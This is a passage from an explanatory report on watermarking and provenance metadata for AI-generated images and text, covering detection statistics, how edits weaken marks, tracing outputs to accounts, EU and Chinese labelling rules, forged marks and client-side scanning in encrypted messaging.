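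d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked version, d measures how different they look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε would make the mark sturdier, but people would start to notice it. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use one kind of mark for all its image models and offer it to other companies.

To turn the score into an answer, the engineers run the decoder on a large set of unmarked pictures and choose a threshold that very few of them exceed. A lower threshold finds more damaged marks but also wrongly flags more unmarked pictures. The operator can also set two thresholds and decline to answer when a score falls between them, which seems wise if the answer might go into a police file.

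Gowal and colleagues tested the version of the watermark that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration, such as cropping, compression, filters and added text. They set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest alterations. The decoder found 99.98% of the marks after alterations of random strength. Its worst result was 98.06%, when the researchers combined several alterations at full strength, compared with 55.96% for the best competing system.

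A false-positive rate of 0.1% is low enough for an analyst checking a few posters, but it would be a nuisance for a service that checked every picture.

These tests cover what ordinary users do to pictures. A skilled person who sets out to destroy a mark is harder to defend against, and Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image marks. But most people who forward a meme have no reason to remove the mark, and many probably don't know it exists.

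### Text watermarks and why length matters

A provider can only mark plain text through the choice of words. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern more often than they would by chance.

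The easiest version to follow is the *green list*, which Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, trace to work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023. At each step the key and the preceding words divide the model's vocabulary into a favoured ("green") list and the rest, and the software slightly raises the probability of every favoured token. The detector rebuilds the same lists from the key and counts how many of the text's tokens are on them. It does not need the model or the original prompt. If T is the number of tokens, g the number on the favoured list and γ the share expected by chance, the detector's score is:

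z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance would produce. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how much that number typically varies by chance.

If γ = 0.5 and the watermark raises the favoured share to 70%, a 20-token chat message would contain 14 favoured tokens instead of the expected 10, so z is 4/√5, or about 1.8. About one unmarked message in 17 would score at least that high by chance. A 200-token text would contain 140 favoured tokens instead of 100, so z is 40/√50, or about 5.7. Fewer than one unmarked text in 100 million would score that high by chance.

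With these values, z is 0.4 × √T, so a text has to be four times as long to double its score. The three sentences that went with the lion poster might come to 40 tokens, with a z of about 2.5. That could be a useful hint to an analyst with one suspicious caption, but if Discord applied the same cut-off to a million unmarked captions of that length, it would wrongly flag more than 8,000.

A manifesto gives the detector far more text to test. If heavy editing cut the favoured share of a 5,000-token manifesto from 70% to 55%, z would still be about 7. Passages copied from somebody else's manifesto would weaken the signal, though, because the model did not choose those words. Police who had seized a phone could join 20 short messages into one 400-token text, but this would work only if the same marked model had written most of them.

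Subject matter also affects how easily a watermark can be detected. Anthropic points out that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" the only right word is "Mathematica", so that word can't carry a watermark. An extremist text full of scripture, slogans and quotations from official statements would also have predictable wording, so it might need to be longer than a rambling personal essay for a detector to find the watermark.

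The software blogger Goedecke argues that a provider can't just check whether its model would plausibly have written the text, because many people naturally write like an AI model, while hardly anyone would reproduce a keyed pattern by accident.

### SynthID's tournament and OpenAI's textGrain

The green list changes the model's probabilities a little, which could affect the quality of the writing. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, uses *tournament sampling* to avoid this. In a small version with three rounds:

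1. The model draws eight candidates for the next token according to its own probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times.
2. The key and the preceding words assign each word a 0 or a 1 for each round.
3. In the first round the candidates meet in pairs. A word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The four winners play a second round with new numbers, and the two that remain play a third. The final winner goes into the text.

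To check a text, the detector recomputes these numbers for the words that appear and averages them. The average is about one half for ordinary text and higher for marked text, because words with 1s tended to win. The real system uses more rounds. Since all the candidates are drawn from the model's probabilities, and the key is as likely to favour one word as another, the watermark doesn't change each word's chance of being chosen when averaged over many keys. Claude's watermark is a version of this system. Anthropic cites a Google test on live Gemini traffic, in which users' ratings showed no significant difference between marked and unmarked answers.

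OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, also leaves the average probabilities unchanged. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号* (樊, 2026) reports another weather example, which textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, gave to a Chinese newspaper. If a model would pick "warm" or "cold" with equal probability, half of the possible keys might raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely on average across the keys, but a detector with the key can look for the shift that key produces.

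textGrain differs from some earlier schemes in leaving part of the choice to luck even once the key is fixed. Otherwise the same prompt could keep producing the same answer. The designers measure the model's freedom of choice by its *entropy*, which is higher when the next word is harder to predict, and they set a limit β on the share of it that the key may use up. Raising β strengthens the signal but makes repeated answers more alike.

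Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that this design makes the mark harder to detect after editing. They consider a text of n tokens in which the share that still carries the mark after editing shrinks like n^−p, while the model's chance of choosing anything except its most likely word shrinks like n^−q. Detection is possible when 2p + q < 1 for Gumbel-max, an earlier scheme, but only when 2p + 2q < 1 for textGrain in its basic form. Very roughly, with q = 0.2 and 10,000 tokens, a Gumbel-max mark could still be detectable if 2.5% of the tokens carried it, while textGrain would need about 6%. The difference comes from a particular feature of how textGrain divides up its choices. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy scheme that preserves the same amount of randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

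This result is about what happens as texts become very long, so it doesn't give a detection rate for a message of ordinary length. It therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's comparisons, in which textGrain did at least as well as the other methods tested, including SynthID for text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, notes that OpenAI published no figures for those comparisons.

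### What providers now mark, and what EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems. It does not require messaging services to look for the marks.

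A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Search Engine Journal reports that it had about 190 signatories by the end of July, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part on marking and detection. Information Age notes an exception for "very short text", and United Nations University puts the Code's limit at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Most chat messages and nearly all poster captions would fall below it. The limit seems sensible, since 20 or 40 tokens give a detector little evidence, but it means that much of what people post in closed groups need not carry a text mark.

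The law seems to have made a real difference to whether providers mark text. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI had dropped plans for a text watermark after a company survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use the service less if it had one. A provider is less likely to lose users by marking its text when its main competitors must do the same.

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced that its products conformed to the standard and that it was adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It extended SynthID to audio on 31 July. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, announced text marking and described the technology as still early, with significant limitations. Rijo reports that ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU were to get marked text within weeks,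 while business customers anywhere could turn it on for their own products. Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, could not confirm by 6 November that the mark had reached users.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region, and it attaches C2PA metadata to supported files. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models covered, which now include many released before August. In a closed group in Canada, a long text from a current Claude model should therefore carry a watermark, while one from ChatGPT normally would not.

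Smaller image tools may lag behind larger ones in marking their output. Nemecek and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. Article 50 of the EU AI Act should have raised these numbers for tools offered in the EU. But an extremist can choose a tool that ignores the law or run an open-weight model at home, and the output may carry no mark.

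### Following the poster and its text

Suppose the lion poster leaves the provider with both a C2PA manifest and an image watermark, and a member posts it in the group of 40. Both survive end-to-end encryption, because the recipient's phone restores exactly the file that the sender's app encrypted. The damage happens if the app makes a smaller copy before encrypting it, or if a member edits the picture before passing it on.

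Web guides contradict one another about which messaging apps remove metadata, and careful tests have concentrated on social networks. The publication Indicator ran one such test in March 2026, summarised by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news media. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every OpenAI image and video in the test. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had written its label in a different kind of metadata, which those three platforms apparently did not read. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a platform has removed the metadata. The test did not cover WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram or Discord, so analysts should be prepared to find no usable manifest in files from those apps and should also check for a watermark.

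The table lists measured detection rates for the changes that the poster and a longer text might go through. Nemecek and colleagues tested Pixel Seal, Meta's image watermark.

| What happens | Signed metadata | How often the detector found the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Software recompresses the poster | Hash no longer matches, or manifest gone | 500 of 500 images (Pixel Seal) |
| Someone crops 10% and enlarges the rest | The same, unless the editing app signs the new version | 500 of 500 (Pixel Seal) |
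| Someone takes a screenshot (simulated) | The new file lacks the original manifest | 500 of 500 (Pixel Seal) |
| Someone adds text or a logo | Hash no longer matches | 100% (SynthID) |
| Several harsh edits at once | Hash no longer matches, or manifest gone | 98.06% (SynthID) |
| Someone copies 400 tokens of text unchanged | Pasted text has no manifest | 92% (textGrain) |
| Someone replaces 10% of the words with synonyms | No manifest | 66% (textGrain) |
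| Someone replaces 25% of the words | No manifest | 17% (textGrain) |

The image results are strong, but they come from simulations. Nemecek and colleagues imitated a screenshot by shrinking each picture to 75% of its size, compressing it and enlarging it again. They did not send the pictures through a real chat app, and a meme that passes through ten groups may be compressed and cropped several times. SynthID's 98.06% for combined edits is perhaps a better guide to how well a watermark would survive that. A photograph of somebody's screen, taken at an angle and with glare, could be harder still. Even a perfect score on 500 images is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

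The text results are much weaker. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, set to flag about 1% of unmarked passages, found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. The editing results in the table, reported by 樊, come from 400-token texts, roughly 300 words. When one word in four was replaced, the detector found the mark in about one text in six.

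The fall may be this steep, even with three-quarters of the words unchanged, partly because each word choice depends partly on the preceding words, so replacing one word also disrupts the pattern in the words after it. Suppose a green-list scheme uses the four preceding tokens and somebody replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. A token still carries the signal only if it and the four before it are all original, which has a probability of 0.75^5, or about 24%. With the 70% favoured share from before, the z-score of a 400-token text would fall from 8 to about 1.9.

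Rewriting a whole text does more damage to the watermark, but sometimes leaves a trace. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely and that replacing every word will. Adobe Experience League describes follow-up work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in which the green-list mark could survive paraphrasing by people and by machines, though the detector sometimes needed a much longer text for a confident result. This follows from the formula, because if paraphrasing leaves a quarter of the signal, the text has to be 16 times as long to reach the same z. A manifesto might be long enough, but the mark is almost certainly undetectable in a caption that another chatbot has rewritten.

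Translation replaces nearly every word, so the original mark is unlikely to survive. Anthropic lists translation among the things that can make its mark undetectable but doesn't say how often this happens. But a translation by Claude carries a new Claude mark, because Claude chose all the new words. If an Islamic State supporter writes a statement without AI and has Claude translate it, the English version may test positive. If ChatGPT wrote the original, an analyst who found the Claude mark would go to Anthropic, which might have the translation request but would know nothing about how the original was written.

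### When metadata and watermark disagree

A picture can contain both a watermark showing that AI made it and a valid C2PA manifest describing it as a person's work. Nemecek and colleagues call this an "integrity clash". It can happen without anybody breaking the cryptography. If somebody opens an AI picture in an editing program that supports C2PA, makes a small change and exports it, the program can sign a manifest that mentions only the edit. The standard doesn't require the signer to disclose that AI made the original, or the program to check for a watermark before signing.

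The researchers made 500 pictures with an open-weight image model and gave each a Pixel Seal watermark, which stores 256 bits (ones and zeros). Their detector read the bits back and counted a mark as present if at least 75% were correct. In an unmarked picture, about half should be correct by chance. Unmarked pictures averaged 50.2% and marked ones 99.9%. No marked picture fell below 90%, even after cropping or a simulated screenshot, so the detector found every one.

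The researchers then signed one set of the marked pictures with an honest manifest and another with a manifest that mentioned only human editing. They uploaded a picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking website, once with each manifest. The site described the picture as AI-generated when the manifest was honest and as edited by a person when it was misleading. It did warn that it did not recognise the issuer of the certificate, because the researchers had created their own. A commercial editing program with a recognised certificate would not have triggered that warning.

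The proposed remedy is to check both the signed manifest and the watermark and compare the results. A program that did this classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with misleading manifests. The perfect score depends on the watermark surviving, because if editing had destroyed it, the program would have had nothing to compare the misleading manifest with.

This hardly matters for the lion poster, since nobody in the group cares whether a person drew it. It matters more for a fake photograph of an atrocity, which a group might use to provoke anger or revenge. A member could show doubters a valid manifest as apparent proof that the picture was real. An analyst who finds that the two marks conflict should trust the manifest's account less, but the conflict alone does not show intent to deceive. A photographer who used AI for part of a picture and an ordinary editing program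 for the rest could accidentally cause the same conflict.

Attackers can also add a false watermark to incriminating material so that it appears to come from someone else's model, as Gowal and colleagues discuss. A provider that receives a marked poster should therefore check its own records for a matching request before acting against anyone.

### Somebody has to check

A marked poster in a closed group is detected only if someone with a copy submits it to a detector, and in a group of like-minded people there may be nobody who wants to. Discord could check pictures automatically as they reach its servers, but Signal and WhatsApp can't, because their servers never have a readable copy.

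Pictures are fairly easy to check once they have left the group. OpenAI runs a public website where anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF, and offers organisations an API. Anthropic has a free checker for its C2PA metadata. Access is much narrower for text. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector, because the tool can miss marks and produce false positives. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, police forces, journalists, independent researchers and EU civil society organisations. Goedecke reads the Code as eventually requiring free detection for everyone in the EU. Until then, a group member who wants a text checked would have to persuade someone with access to do it.

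Unrestricted testing would let people keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. A teacher or employer might also treat a false positive as proof that a text was AI-generated. I think restricted access is the right choice for now, provided that analysts of extremist material can get access quickly.

Even an approved analyst may not know which detector to use. Each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't find OpenAI's mark. If the analyst tried ten detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, an unmarked text would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false match. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports finding 91–95% of its marks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If every provider matched that false-positive rate, the combined risk would fall to about 1%. A single detector for all providers would be simpler,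 and a May 2026 study by the European Commission includes this under interoperability, one of its criteria for judging text-marking methods.

A negative result is weak evidence that AI wasn't used. The text may be too short, or it may come from a ChatGPT user outside the EU, a model released before marking began, or a model run on someone's own computer. OpenAI warns that its tools may have produced a file even if the checker finds no signal.

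A positive result is much better evidence of origin, but it reveals almost nothing about harm. Suppose that 60% of harmless lion posters and 60% of extremist ones carry a watermark. Finding the mark then doesn't change the odds that a poster is extremist. A platform that treated marked pictures as suspicious would mostly inconvenience people who use AI for birthday cards and football memes. The same is true of marked text, and, as 樊 notes, a detector can't show how much of a text a person wrote.

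The mark is most useful after somebody has recognised the material as extremist from its caption, its symbols or the conversation around it. An analyst with a screenshot of the poster can then use the mark to work out which of a dozen companies to contact. But Anthropic's text mark contains nothing about the user, and OpenAI's checker does not identify who made a file or why, so the company would still have to find out which account the material came from.

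## Tracing a recovered file or text to the account that made it

Suppose the analyst in the opening example finds a watermark in the screenshot of the lion poster and sends the picture to the right provider. The provider has to find one account among perhaps 100 million. It might read an account number from the watermark, search its stored outputs for the same picture, or look up a record number in the file's signed metadata. Each method depends on records that the provider kept before anyone complained.

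| Method | What the provider must store | What editing does |
|---|---|---|
| Account number in a watermark | A list of numbers and accounts, for as long as it wants to trace old outputs | Makes some bits unreadable or wrong |
| Search of stored outputs | Every output, or a code computed from it, until a copy turns up | Makes the copy less similar to the original |
| Record number in metadata | A list linking each number to a request and an account, until a copy turns up | Often removes the number altogether |

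The screenshot doesn't contain the original metadata, so the provider has only the first two options for the poster.

### Account numbers in watermarks

Many watermarks are the same for every user, so they can identify the provider but not the account. In *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024), Jiang, Guo and colleagues instead gave each account its own 64-bit string, which the software hides in every picture the user makes. To trace a picture, the provider reads the hidden string and compares it with every account's string. It picks the account whose string has the most matching bits, provided at least 58 match.

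The researchers simulated 100,000 users and tested the method on small pictures (128 by 128 pixels). On unedited pictures, it identified the right account more than 94% of the time, even for the user with the lowest accuracy. JPEG compression reduced accuracy little until it was heavy enough to degrade the picture too. The method also did well in a test with a million users, but the researchers calculated the result for 100 million rather than testing it.

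An account number for 100 million users needs at least 27 bits, because 26 bits allow only about 67 million combinations. With 27 bits, about three-quarters of the 134 million combinations would be assigned, so one misread bit would usually produce another customer's number. With 64 bits, only about one combination in 184 billion is assigned. A slightly damaged string will then almost certainly match no account, and the provider can look for the nearest assigned number.

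A provider could also number each output instead of each account. If 100 million users made 1,000 pictures each, the numbers would need to be at least 37 bits long. Numbering outputs would protect privacy better, because someone who could read the marks on two posters wouldn't learn that they came from the same account.

Text has much less room for an account number. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *Pin It on Anyone*, list many schemes for embedding one, including StealthInk from 2025 and XMark from 2026. In a simple version, each bit of the number decides which half of the vocabulary the software favours at certain points in the text. A 200-token text has about seven tokens for each of the 27 bits. If 70% of the tokens come from the favoured half, as in the earlier green-list example, a majority of the seven will indicate the correct bit about 87% of the time. The chance of getting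 all 27 bits right is then under 3%.

With 100 tokens per bit, the recovered account number would almost always be right, but the text would need to be 2,700 tokens long. Error correction can shorten this, but the theoretical minimum under the same assumptions is about 230 tokens. The 40-token caption that went with the poster could at best narrow 100 million accounts down to a few million.

### Searching stored outputs

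A provider that stores everything its model writes can trace text that carries no watermark. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* to counter paraphrasing, which weakens watermarks but mostly preserves meaning. When someone submits a text, software compares it with every stored output and reports a match if the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold.

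In one experiment with 300-token answers, a watermark was detectable in 55.8% of texts after heavy paraphrasing by another model, while the search of stored outputs caught 97.8%. With databases of 15 million outputs and a threshold set to flag 1% of human-written texts, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, down from 98.3% and 90.0% with a million outputs. It caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases that were 20 tokens long, and needed about 50 tokens to do well.

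These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often the search would find the right account. Krishna and colleagues were testing whether a model had written the text, so a high score counted as a success even if it came from another user's answer on the same subject. In an investigation, such a match would point to the wrong account. This serious mistake is likely if several members of a group have copied the same prompt and received similar captions.

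The size of the database matters too. Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's outputs would take 5 terabytes a month, which was affordable even in 2023, but a large service now probably produces 15 million outputs in well under a day. Five rounds of paraphrasing can also cut the accuracy of database searches by 75%, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023).

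For pictures, the provider can store a perceptual hash of each output and search for hashes close to that of the recovered copy. A heavy crop or a large caption may change the hash too much for a match. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) concluded in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that this matching is expensive at scale and can't give high-confidence results. They still consider it valuable for manual forensic work in high-risk cases, and the analyst's request fits that description.

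OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal image and audio search tools for its video app, which closed in April 2026. The company said the tools built on earlier systems for ChatGPT images and could trace videos "back to Sora with high accuracy". That doesn't establish that OpenAI could always trace a video to the account that made it, although many Sora videos also carried a visible watermark with the creator's name.

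OpenAI has apparently traced text to an account at least once. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what may be the first known US federal warrant of this kind. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who described his use of ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Investigators obtained a warrant for the account behind them, and OpenAI seems to have complied by providing a spreadsheet of data. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* points out that the prompts appeared to have nothing to do with the alleged crimes. There would therefore have been no reason for a classifier to flag them.

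Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely in that case, because a matching account had to contain one specific prompt and two long, specific replies. A warrant based on three sentences about waiting brothers would be much less reliable. OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2025) requires police requests to identify the account unambiguously, but Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that rule if a prompt matched several users.

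### Record numbers and China's labelling rules

A record number in a file's metadata means nothing to most people who see it, but the provider can look it up. If the number survives, the provider does not have to guess which output is most similar to the recovered file.

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put three things in a file's metadata: information that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels.

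The accompanying national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, includes a field for a unique number that the provider gives each item, but no field for the user's identity. The authorities would need the provider's own records to trace the number to a person. The Measures set a retention period only when a user asks for output without a visible label. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

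The Chinese format also has fields for the platform that distributes the content and for a second number that the platform assigns. With both numbers, investigators could ask the AI company who made a poster and ask the platform who posted it. But both numbers are in the metadata, so a screenshot contains neither.

For C2PA records, Young and colleagues suggest working around this with the watermark link described earlier. The provider keeps a copy of the signed manifest on a server, and a detector uses the identifier in the watermark to fetch it. The analyst's screenshot might then lead to a record if the watermark survived and the provider had not deleted the manifest.

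### How many innocent accounts would match

As with classifiers, even a very accurate comparison can produce many false matches across a large number of accounts. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an unrelated account's number will match the recovered poster closely enough to pass the threshold. Then:

100,000,000 accounts × 1/1,000,000 = 100 false matches

Even if the search found the right account, it would be one name on a list of about 101. If the chance of a false match were one in ten billion, the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.01, or one for every 100 posters checked. That may be good enough for a single investigation, but a provider that checked 5,000 recovered items a year would get about 50 false matches.

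The provider can get the same improvement by searching fewer accounts. If only 10,000 accounts in its logs asked for a picture of a lion in the relevant month, a one-in-a-million chance of a false match per account also gives 0.01 expected false matches. This works only if the group member made the poster in that month, with a request the provider recognises.

Jiang and colleagues' threshold is stricter than either example. If the bits read from an unmarked picture were like coin tosses, the chance of matching at least 58 of an account's 64 would be about 4.5 in a trillion. Across 100 million accounts, about one unmarked picture in 2,200 would match an account. However, real decoders can read ones more often than zeros, or the reverse. If each bit had a 55% chance of matching, a bias the researchers allow for in their own calculation for 100 million users, their formula would give a false-match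 rate of up to 6%.

The researchers found almost no false matches in practice and describe the formula as pessimistic. But they tested only 1,000 unmarked pictures, too few to rule out a false-match rate of one in 1,000. A provider that wanted to use the method in police referrals would need to test its own decoder on millions of pictures.

Several pictures from the same person make the result more reliable. In one experiment, taking a majority vote over several pictures raised the average success rate from 99.8% to 100.0%. Investigators should be careful about combining pictures from a closed group, because different members may have made them.

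### Forged marks

The calculations so far assume that errors are accidental, but someone may also try to put the blame on another user. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is hard with the better image watermarks unless the attacker has full access to the system. Text watermarks look weaker. Batorski and colleagues tested five methods and could usually alter a marked text so that the decoder returned a different account, even without the provider's secret key.

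Record numbers can end up on the wrong file too. The Chinese standard reserves a field for security information that would tie the label to the content, but providers don't have to use it. Without it, a genuine number on a poster may belong to someone else's unrelated picture.

The provider should check its own records here too. If the watermark points to a user whose stored outputs include no lion poster, the provider should suspect a forgery or a misreading. Deleting outputs quickly protects privacy, but it also removes evidence that could clear an innocent user. If the output is gone, the provider should treat the match as a lead, not as grounds for a ban or a referral. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which presents another scheme for carrying user identifiers in text, similarly advises against treating a detected mark as the only evidence in high-stakes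 cases.

### The maker and the person who posted it

A recovered item can be hard to trace, and even a correct match identifies only the account that made it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs…*, report that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had a classifier for recognising its own audio, but the classifier gave the phone recording only a 2% chance of being synthetic or coming from its tools.

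Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company, removed background noise and silences from the recording, cut it into 155 short pieces and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. It concluded that the audio almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. The company's classifier gave the cleaned recording a score of 84%. ElevenLabs then traced the audio to a user and suspended the account, according to a person familiar with the matter.

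Paul Carpenter, the street magician who made the audio, said a political consultant had hired him. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he told the Associated Press (*Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall*, 2024). The consultant, Steve Kramer, admitted commissioning the call, and Carpenter said he had not known how it would be distributed (Axios, *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall*, 2024). Suspending Carpenter's account did not affect Kramer, who had planned the call.

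ElevenLabs is unusually clear in saying publicly that its systems can link content to the account that made it. ConductAtlas reproduces similar wording from the company's safety policy. Neither statement covers how the tracing works or how often it fails.

In a closed group, the person who made the output may have even less to do with the harm than Carpenter did. A gym owner might make a lion picture and put it on a public website, where a group member finds it and adds an extremist caption. The provider would correctly trace the picture to the gym owner, who has done nothing wrong. If the provider still has the original output, it can at least see that somebody added the caption later. It should also look at the account's other requests before taking action.

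To find out who posted the picture, investigators need information from the messaging service or a member of the group. If the group uses Signal, police would probably need a member's phone.

### Anonymous dissidents

A provider that can trace an extremist's poster to an account can do the same with a protester's. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status. The concern is realistic, since Gadget Review's *DOJ Reportedly Hunts Down Anonymous ICE Critics on Reddit and X* describes grand jury subpoenas to identify people who had anonymously criticised US immigration enforcement on social media. In China, every labelled file has a reference number, and maliciously removing it is illegal. A person who makes a satirical picture of an official there has to worry about who can look up the number.

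Jiang and colleagues propose that only trusted bodies, such as the provider, should be able to read user-level marks. This would stop an employer or a stalker from unmasking someone, but it offers little protection against a government that can compel the provider to look up the account. Dissidents would be safer if the provider had never put an account number in the image. Searching stored outputs is safer for them in one respect, because it stops working once the provider deletes those outputs. A permanent account number in a watermark can be traced from every copy for as long as the provider keeps the list of accounts, and a list of 100 million accounts would take up less than 2 gigabytes.

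## Scanning content in end-to-end encrypted apps

A provider can start tracing the lion poster only once somebody hands over a copy. If the group uses Signal or WhatsApp, software could look for the poster only on members' phones, before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. This is called *client-side scanning*. It can find copies of pictures that somebody has already listed, but AI tools produce new pictures faster than anyone can list them. The EU and the UK have argued for years about whether to allow or require client-side scanning, almost entirely because of child sexual abuse material rather than extremist propaganda.

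### From a picture to a report

Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed research on moderating end-to-end encrypted services, with subjects ranging from malware and spam to hate speech and terrorist content. They treat moderation as a pipeline with several stages, of which detection is only one. This is a helpful way to look at client-side scanning, because the same matching software can be fairly harmless or very intrusive depending on who writes the list and who learns of a match. For the lion poster, the pipeline might run as follows:

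1. Specialists decide that the poster is prohibited, compute its perceptual hash and add the hash to a list.
2. The messaging company builds the list into its app.
3. A member chooses a picture to send, and the app computes its hash.
4. The app compares this hash with the list and counts a match if it is close enough to any entry.
5. If there is a match, the app shows a warning, refuses to send the picture, or sends a report to a reviewer, perhaps with a copy.
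6. Unless it has blocked the picture, the app encrypts and sends it as usual.

"Close enough" has a simple definition. A typical perceptual hash is a string of bits, and the distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. The app reports a match when

distance(h(x), h(y)) ≤ t

where x is the member's picture, y is a listed picture, h computes the hash and t is a limit that the operator chooses. Suppose the hash has 256 bits and t is 31. A recompressed copy of the poster might differ from the original in five bits and would match. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, about 128 would differ, and an accidental match would practically never happen. Real pictures are less random than that, since two portraits against a white wall have much the same pattern of light and dark. Raising t finds more edited copies but also more innocent pictures.

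Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, tested the hash that Microsoft developed for child abuse images. It recognised compressed pictures well but cropped pictures less well. Memes are harder to match than most pictures because people routinely crop them and add captions. Young and colleagues warn that an organisation may be unable to move its list from a weak hash function to a new one, presumably because it would need the original pictures to compute the new hashes.

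### Hiding the list

An operator has good reason not to put a readable list of hashes on every phone, because people could check their pictures against it before sending them. The hashes may also reveal information about the original pictures. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers with a low budget could recover such information using generative AI. These removal tools help people take intimate pictures of themselves off the internet, so a leaked list could harm the people it was meant to protect.

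*Private matching* lets a phone and a server compare hashes without revealing them to each other. In a simple version, the server picks a secret number k and publishes y^k in place of each listed hash y, using arithmetic that makes it impractical to recover y or k. To check a picture with hash x, the phone picks a random number r and sends x^r. The server raises this to the power k and returns the result. The phone then undoes r, which leaves x^k, and looks for that value on the published list. The server receives only x^r, which looks random, and the phone learns only whether its picture is on the list.

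This arithmetic finds only identical hashes. To match edited copies, the designer therefore needs either a hash function that usually gives an edited copy the same hash as the original or more computationally demanding cryptography that can measure the distance between hashes. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) takes the second approach, using *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

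Keeping the list hidden protects the operator and the victims, but it also stops users from inspecting it. If a government secretly added a protest poster to the list, users couldn't tell from the app.

### Classifiers and private warnings

To find material that nobody has listed, the app could run a classifier on the phone that recognises a type of picture, such as nudity or a particular flag, instead of a particular file. The error rate is much higher than with list matching, and the classifier would have even less context than the model provider's classifiers do. It could scan the rest of the chat for context, but that would reduce users' privacy.

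The response to a match can also stay on the phone. Apple's Communication Safety feature warns children about nude pictures that they are about to view or send. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a commenter who points out that this feature tries to protect children from nudity, whereas the proposed EU scanning aims to catch adults who share abuse images. A warning that nobody else sees is far less intrusive than a report. It helps a recipient who doesn't want the picture, but most of the 40 people in the invented group joined for this sort of material and would dismiss the warning.

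### Apple's plan of 2021

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The plan did not cover messages, and users could avoid the check by turning off iCloud photo sharing, as the technical blog Educated Guesswork pointed out.

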